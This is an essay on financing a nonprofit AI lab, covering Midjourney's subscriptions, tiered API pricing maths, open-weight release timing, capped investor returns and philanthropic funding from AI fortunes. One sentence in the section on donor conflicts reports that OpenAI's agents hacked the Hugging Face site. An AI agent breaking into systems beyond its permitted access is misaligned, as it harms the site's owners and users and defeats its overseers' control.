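Midjourney required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to buy one of its two most expensive plans, so it could charge them more without negotiating with each one. Requests in its slower mode wait until chips are free, so they cost the seller less than requests it has to answer at once. A nonprofit lab could serve academics the same way and keep its fastest service for customers who pay for it.

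Midjourney also had a free tier, but it suspended free trials in March 2023. Holz blamed heavy demand and people who made repeated accounts to avoid paying. Free use of an expensive service is at risk under any owner unless somebody has agreed to pay for it. Edison had outside shareholders when it cut its academic allowance, but Midjourney had none when it ended its free trials.

Midjourney had not opened a public API by the end of 2025, and its terms barred customers from automating the service, so it is evidence about paid access in general and only indirectly about APIs. In 2025 it asked businesses whether they would want an API, and it licensed some of its technology to Meta. A nonprofit could make a similar licensing deal.

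The subscriptions have supported a fairly ambitious research programme. By 2025 Midjourney had released the seventh version of its image model and its first video model, and had started a hardware team. Holz described the long-term aim as software that generates whole worlds people can move through in real time.

### Why Midjourney could start from subscriptions

A small group could afford to train Midjourney's first models. Holz told The Register in 2022 that training an image model cost about $50,000 per attempt and that a good one could take three to twenty attempts, or $150,000 to $1 million in total. If each subscriber paid $30 a month and half of that went on serving them, the remaining $180 a year from about 5,600 subscribers would cover a $1 million model within a year.

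The same calculation is discouraging for a general-purpose lab, which would need about 2.4 million such subscribers to cover the $433 million that Anthropic spent on computing in 2023. The comparison is rough because some of that money went on serving customers, but a lab has to spend most of the money for a first model before anybody subscribes.

Image models were cheaper partly because they were much smaller. A good one in 2022 could have around a billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Customers were also easier to please, because a picture with an odd hand in the background may still be worth paying for, while a program with one wrong line may not run. Midjourney could also build on methods other researchers had published.

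Midjourney did not pay for its training pictures either. Holz told Forbes in 2022 that the company had collected them from across the internet without asking the artists. Disney and Universal have sued it for copyright infringement, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit in September 2025. If courts make Midjourney pay, its early research will have cost more than $50,000 an attempt. A charity that wanted to license its data from the start would need more money up front.

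A lab that followed the same path, starting small and putting every surplus into a larger model, would find it hard to reach the frontier because the leaders are growing too. If a new lab can spend $1 million on computing when a leader spends $433 million, and both quadruple their budgets every year, the leader will still be spending 433 times as much five years later. The new lab can catch up only if its sales grow faster than the leader's even though its models are worse. It might find a much cheaper way to train, but competitors with more chips could soon use the method too.

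Midjourney's path looks more promising for a nonprofit with a narrower product, such as a voice model, a weather model or a tool for one branch of science. Such a lab could also start from an existing open-weight model and pay only to adapt it. Its founders would have to donate or lend the first few hundred thousand dollars, because they could not own the lab as Holz could own Midjourney. After that, subscribers could pay for each new version, and the lab would not need to offer anyone a claim on its profits.

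## A hypothetical nonprofit lab: what tiered prices and outside finance could cover

Suppose a nonprofit wants to run a general-purpose AI lab somewhat larger than Ai2 and pay for it by selling API access. All the lab's figures here are illustrative. It spends $200 million a year on research, including training new models. Serving a million tokens costs it $2, and it charges companies $6 for them.

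### The break-even volume

Each tier contributes its margin multiplied by its volume. Sales cover the research when the contributions of all tiers add up to the research budget:

Σ (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*) × *qᵢ* = *R*

For each tier *i*, *p* is the price per million tokens, *c* is the cost of serving a million tokens, and *q* is the number of tokens in millions. *R* is the research budget.

If the lab sells only to companies, it keeps $4 per million tokens after serving costs and has to sell 50 trillion tokens a year. This brings in $300 million, of which the lab spends a third on serving customers. That share is plausible, since Anthropic's would be 28% if it used half of its computing to serve customers.

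If researchers also use 5 trillion tokens a year through a free tier, serving those tokens costs $10 million, so the lab has to sell companies another 2.5 trillion tokens. The table shows how quickly this requirement grows as the price falls.

| Case | Commercial price | Margin | Tokens the lab must sell each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | $6.00 | $4.00 | 50 trillion |
| With the free research tier | $6.00 | $4.00 | 52.5 trillion |
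| With the free tier, after a 20% price cut | $4.80 | $2.80 | 75 trillion |
| With the free tier, after open weights push the price to $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 420 trillion |

Open weights can have this effect because cloud companies hosting the same model can compete only on price and service, so the price tends towards the cost of serving. In the example, the price falls by 58%, but the lab has to sell eight times as much.

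Because margins are this thin, the volume the lab must sell depends heavily on its serving cost. Cutting that cost from $2 to $1.50 would reduce the required volume from 420 trillion tokens to 207.5 trillion. But a rival with the same $1.50 cost could charge $1.90. If the lab's own cost were still $2, it would lose money on every sale at that price and could not fund its research at any volume.

Tax can also raise the requirement. If the lab owed 21% on its whole surplus, it would need about $253 million before tax to have $200 million left. Even without the free tier, it would have to sell 63 trillion tokens at $6 to earn that surplus.

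### Today's prices and volumes

The $6 figure has to be an average, because text the model writes costs more than text it reads. Providers also give a large discount on cached text, which is text the customer resends soon after the model has processed it. The table's last two columns assume that customers send ten tokens for each one they receive.

| Model | Read | Read from cache | Written | Average, nothing cached | Average, 80% of reading cached |
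|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.45 | $2.69 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $10.91 | $5.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $10.91 | $5.38 |

The Claude prices come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the OpenAI prices come from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-tracking site. The averages leave out the fee for storing text in the cache.

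By this measure, $6 is a high price. It is slightly more than Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5 without caching, and more than a customer who caches heavily pays for either leading model. A lab whose models were a year behind would struggle to charge that much for general use. It would need to offer something the leaders lack, such as a model for one branch of science or a promise never to train on customers' data.

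Prices are also falling. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20%, which put it 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cut as part of a price war. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at Anthropic's new price. If the example lab made a similar cut, it would have to sell 43% more tokens unless its serving costs also fell.

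The lab may not win customers with cheap tokens, because a weaker model may need more of them to finish a job. In a coding test Franzen cites, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at one setting, while Opus 5.5, whose tokens were half the price, cost $12.82 at its highest setting for almost the same score.

These volumes look less daunting next to Google's API traffic. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's model APIs handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, Google serves 50 trillion tokens in about 26 hours and 420 trillion in about nine days. The lab would need sales equal to about 0.3% of that traffic at $6, or 2.5% at $2.50.

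At $6 per million tokens, about 53 large customers could supply the smaller amount if each used a trillion tokens a year and paid the lab $6 million. At $2.50, the lab would need 420 customers of that size. For comparison, venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported early in 2026 that Microsoft expected more than 250 of its customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year.

The lab might struggle to find so many buyers for an open model. In September 2025, Tunguz (2025) put open-source models at only 1–3% of the market for running AI models. That share may have grown since, but many hosts compete for it.

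### Who should pay more

A lab that wants to fund research without turning many users away should charge most to the customers whose use depends least on price. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out a rule of this kind for taxes in 1927, and economists have since applied it to businesses with large fixed costs. In its simplest form the rule is:

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = *k* / *e*

Here *e* is the percentage by which a group cuts its use when the price rises by 1%. The number *k* is the same for every group, and the lab sets it just high enough to cover the research budget.

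Suppose companies cut their use by 1.2% for each 1% rise in price, and academics cut theirs by 4%. If *k* is 0.8, margin should make up two-thirds of the price for companies and one-fifth of the price for academics, which gives prices of $6 and $2.50.

So the rule favours a low academic price, but not free access. If academics still used 5 trillion tokens at $2.50 per million, they would contribute $2.5 million, whereas free access would cost the lab $10 million. The lab's scientific mission can justify giving up the $12.5 million difference. Many graduate students have no budget for tokens, and a charity can count supporting their research as part of its purpose.

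The lab could charge more for faster service instead of guessing what every company would pay. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, so customers in a hurry choose to pay more. The lab could give academics slower service for free, answering their requests when its chips would otherwise be idle. If this lowered the cost of serving them to 50 cents per million tokens, the free tier would cost $2.5 million a year.

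### Resale and false academic claims

Tiered prices fail if people who buy cheaply can sell to people who would have paid more. A researcher with free access could run a website that charges strangers $3 per million tokens to pass their requests to the lab. Each million tokens diverted from a paying company costs the lab the full $6, because it loses the sale but still pays to serve the requests.

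False claims to be an academic have the same effect. If companies got 2 trillion free tokens this way, on top of the researchers' 5 trillion, the lab would lose $12 million a year and need to sell 3 trillion more tokens to make up for it.

Resale of API access is easier to police than resale of most goods, because every request passes through the lab's computers. The lab can see when one account sends requests around the clock from many countries. But this requires monitoring users' activity, and some universities will object if that includes reading their requests.

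A small allowance makes cheating less worthwhile. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credits, which expire after a year and cannot be renewed. It reviews applications every three months. At the example lab's commercial price, $1,000 buys about 167 million tokens, so a free tier of 5 trillion tokens would support about 30,000 such grants. A grant of that size would suit a student testing a model's answers to a few thousand questions, but it would be too small for a group that needed millions of answers. The lab could have experts review those larger requests one by one.

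Checking individuals also costs money. Anthropic, which offers 10,000 scientists free access for up to a year, verifies principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, and lets them add their teams. A nonprofit could copy this method, since one check covers a whole group and the group's leader has a reputation to lose. But the method would exclude independent researchers, like the volunteers who started EleutherAI, so the lab would need another way to give them access.

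### When to release the weights

To publish its weights without losing most of its margin, the lab could sell each model exclusively for a while and then release it.

Suppose the lab introduces one model a year, charges $6 while the model is exclusive and $2.50 after its release, and has steady sales throughout. With six months of exclusivity, its average margin is $2.25, and it needs to sell 93 trillion tokens a year to pay for research and the free tier. With nine months, it needs to sell 67 trillion. Both totals are much closer to 52.5 trillion than to 420 trillion.

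This probably overstates the benefit. Customers who can wait six months will do so, and a competitor may release an equally good open model in the meantime. Delay also weakens the lab's claim that its results are freely available, which matters for the tax treatment of its research contracts. But it gives the lab time to see how people misuse a model before publishing it, which cannot be undone.

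Another possibility is a licence that lets anyone study or adapt the model but requires cloud companies to pay for hosting it. The lab would have no serving costs, so at a royalty of $1 per million tokens, it would need other companies to sell 210 trillion tokens a year. It could enforce the licence fairly easily against large hosts, because they advertise what they sell, but it would seldom know when a company ran the model privately on its own machines.

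### How a cap affects an investor's average return

None of these sales can pay for the first model. Suppose the lab needs $200 million before it has anything to sell. A nonprofit cannot sell a claim on its profits, so the lab raises the money through a subsidiary. It wants to cap what investors can earn, as OpenAI did.

An investor's average return is at most the chance of success multiplied by the cap. If the chance is 2% and the cap is 100 times the investment, investors get back $2 on average for each dollar, though they lose everything 98% of the time. If the cap is only 10 times the investment, they get back 20 cents on average. They break even when the cap is one divided by the chance of success, which is 50 in this example.

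| Chance of success | Cap | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 times | $2.00 |
| 2% | 50 times | $1.00 |
| 2% | 10 times | $0.20 |
| 25% | 10 times | $2.50 |
| 25% | 4 times | $1.00 |

Investors also want to be paid for waiting. Someone who could earn 10% a year elsewhere and expects to wait seven years needs an average of $1.95 back for each dollar invested. If the chance of success is 2%, they need a cap of about 97 times their investment. The hundredfold cap for OpenAI's first investors would therefore have offered close to an ordinary expected return if they put its chances that low.

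The product is an upper limit because a lab may succeed without earning enough to reach the cap. A hundredfold return on $200 million is $20 billion. At a margin of $4 per million tokens, the example lab would have to sell 5,000 trillion tokens to pay that return, leaving nothing for research. That is about 30% of Google's API traffic for a year at the current rate.

A medium-sized lab cannot raise money the way OpenAI did in 2019, because even its good outcomes are too small to make up for a high chance of failure. It has to reduce the risk before it approaches investors. If donors paid for a small trial model, and the results raised the chance of success from 2% to 25%, a cap of 8 times the investment would offer investors the same average return, $2 per dollar invested, that required a cap of 100 times at the lower chance.

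### A loan repaid from revenue

A lender could advance the lab $200 million and take 10% of its revenue until it had received $300 million, or 1.5 times the loan. Unlike with an ordinary loan, payments would be small when sales were poor. The total repayment is fixed, so the arrangement also looks less like a share in the lab's profits, though a lawyer would have to check the terms.

At a price of $6 per million tokens, the lender takes 60 cents and the lab's margin falls to $3.40. The lab has to sell about 62 trillion tokens a year to pay for its research and its free tier. The lender receives $37 million a year and collects its $300 million after about eight years of sales. If the first payment arrives two years after the loan, the lender earns about 8% a year.

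The lender earns this only if the lab succeeds. If repayment is capped at 1.5 times the loan, the lender needs a two-in-three chance of full repayment just to break even on average. Few lenders would believe a lab without a product has that chance, so a loan like this suits the second model better than the first.

Paying lenders a share of revenue is also dangerous if the price falls. At $2.50, 10% of revenue is 25 cents, half of the lab's remaining margin, so the sales it needs would double from 420 trillion tokens to 840 trillion. A lab that plans to publish its weights should therefore offer lenders a share of its margin instead, or agree in advance that their percentage of revenue falls with the price.

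Charities have made a great deal of money as investors in such deals. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity, put about $150 million into a company's drug research in return for royalties, and sold its rights for $3.3 billion in 2014. Its return was not capped as low as 1.5 times its investment, and the royalties came from a patented medicine, which keeps its value much longer than an AI model.

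### Foundation investments, prepayments and computing

A foundation can accept terms that a commercial investor would refuse. If it put $100 million into the lab's subsidiary, with a 2% chance of success and returns capped at 10 times its investment, it could expect only $20 million back on average. An investment fund would reject the expected loss of $80 million, but a foundation could treat that loss as a gift, which would leave it with more money on average than granting the full $100 million. Such poor terms would also help the investment pass the IRS test for program-related investments.

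The Gates Foundation bought $52 million of shares in CureVac, a German vaccine company, in 2015. In return, CureVac agreed to make products from the partnership affordable in poor countries. A foundation could similarly make guaranteed academic access a condition of buying shares in the lab's subsidiary. In AI, the closest precedent is the stake that Reid Hoffman's foundation bought in OpenAI's capped-profit company.

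Customers could also pay in advance. If the lab sold tokens for future use at $4.50 per million, a 25% discount, it would have to sell 44 trillion of them to raise $200 million. It would later spend $89 million serving those customers, with no further revenue from them. To cover that cost, the next year's research and the free tier, it would need to sell another 75 trillion tokens at full price. Prepayment brings revenue forward but leaves less for later, so it works best for a modest part of the cost.

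The discount may have to be larger than that. Customers lose their money if the model never arrives, so a customer who thinks the lab has an even chance of delivering it would pay at most half price. Some companies have still made large commitments of this kind to create a supplier. In 2022, Stripe, Alphabet and three others promised $925 million through a fund called Frontier for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier pays some young suppliers in advance, but its larger contracts pay only on delivery. A contract like that wouldn't give the lab money upfront for chips, though the lab could use it to seek a loan.

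The lab could also trade access for computing. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was partly such a trade, whereas Google's $1.8 million in credits for Ai2 was a gift.

A cloud company may offer idle chips more readily than cash, because they cost it less than their list price. In return, it will probably want to sell the lab's model. If it could do so freely, it would push down the price much as open weights would, so the lab should also ask for a royalty. If the royalty were $2 per million tokens and the cloud company paid to serve them, 105 trillion tokens a year would cover the lab's research and free tier.

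### Could donors pay for it in 2026?

Gifts require none of these repayments, and donors who made money from AI now have far more to give than OpenAI's founders could have asked for in 2017. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund and has matched employees' share donations. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit in total.

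KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the 5% fund would hold $75 billion, and a fifth of the company would be worth $300 billion. A $4 billion endowment, about a twentieth of the fund, could support the example lab permanently by paying out 5% a year.

But nobody can make the fund pay for a lab. It will be a company that Anthropic owns, with no minimum payout and no duty to publish tax returns, so Anthropic will decide what it supports. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for scientific institutions inside the company, so a nonprofit lab would be asking the fund to pay for much the same work elsewhere.

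Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a more likely donor. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, more than all the cash donations OpenAI's nonprofit received. The grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

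Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it supports to budget for more computing and for salaries that can attract top researchers, the two costs that OpenAI struggled to meet as a charity. Coefficient Giving can also act fast. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

The example lab would still have to persuade Coefficient Giving. In *Project Tailwind*, its call for new AI safety organisations, Coefficient says it looks for founders who pursue "social good that the markets won't provide". Companies already sell API access to many general-purpose models, so the lab's best case would rest on what they do not sell, such as full access to training data and checkpoints, or safety research that depends on training large models in unusual ways.

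Another obstacle is the shortage of people who can judge funding proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, partly as investments. Most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers.

### How much of the money will arrive

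In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient chief executive Alexander Berger said new AI donors might give about $40 billion a year. The figure builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. It rests on the assumption that donors hold around $400 billion, including the OpenAI Foundation's shares, and spend 10% of it each year.

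Both assumptions could prove wrong. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger himself warns that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies. Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that even the wealthy have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. He expects many new donors to park their money in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replies that these funds seem to pay out about 20% a year on average, though Reich notes that the average includes accounts that pay nothing. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) is also wary of Ransohoff's numbers because of the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

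The example lab could manage even if the pessimists are right. At 1.5% a year, $400 billion yields $6 billion, and the lab needs about 3% of that. But individual donors may prefer other causes. One group of AI workers, for example, gave $40 million to help farm animals (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*).

By contrast, the frontier lab Anthropic is spending about $46 billion a year in 2026, more than all the new giving in Berger's optimistic estimate.

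Gifts would do the most to help a smaller lab afford open weights. If the lab sold 52.5 trillion tokens a year and its price fell from $6 to $2.50 per million tokens, it would lose about $184 million in margin. Donors who wanted the weights public could replace that sum. If they paid for the whole research budget, the lab would have to sell only 20 trillion tokens at $2.50 per million to cover its free tier.

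### Donors whose wealth comes from the lab's rivals

Much of this new money comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which the lab would compete with for customers and staff. At its current size, the lab would have little effect on them, since its revenue of $315 million is about 0.4% of Anthropic's. But a good open model could lower prices across the market, so a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would be funding work that could reduce that fortune. At Anthropic's revenue in late October, a 1% fall in its prices would cost it around $810 million a year, four times the lab's research budget.

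Such a donor may steer the lab in good faith. Someone who holds shares in a company that keeps its weights private may also believe that open weights are dangerous, and so ask the lab not to publish its own. Neither the lab nor the donor could be sure how much the shares had influenced that belief. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told eNCA that they tend to shift their programmes "toward where the money is", so the lab may withhold its weights without being asked.

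The conflict is greater if the lab investigates other companies' models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds, to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, but Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025, and more are joining.

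Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also warns that if independent scrutiny of AI depends on gifts of AI shares, a fall in those shares cuts its funding. For the example lab, a slump in demand for AI would reduce both its sales and its donors' wealth. The lab would have some protection if it lost customers to Anthropic, because donors who hold Anthropic shares would become richer.

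The lab can reduce both risks by asking for several years of funding in advance and selling any donated shares immediately. It could also copy Wikimedia's limit on sales and accept no more than 30% of its budget from people whose wealth comes from any one AI company. With an annual budget of $200 million, it could take up to $60 million a year from donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic and the same from those whose wealth comes from OpenAI. It would have to raise at least $80 million from customers, governments or donors with no stake in either company.
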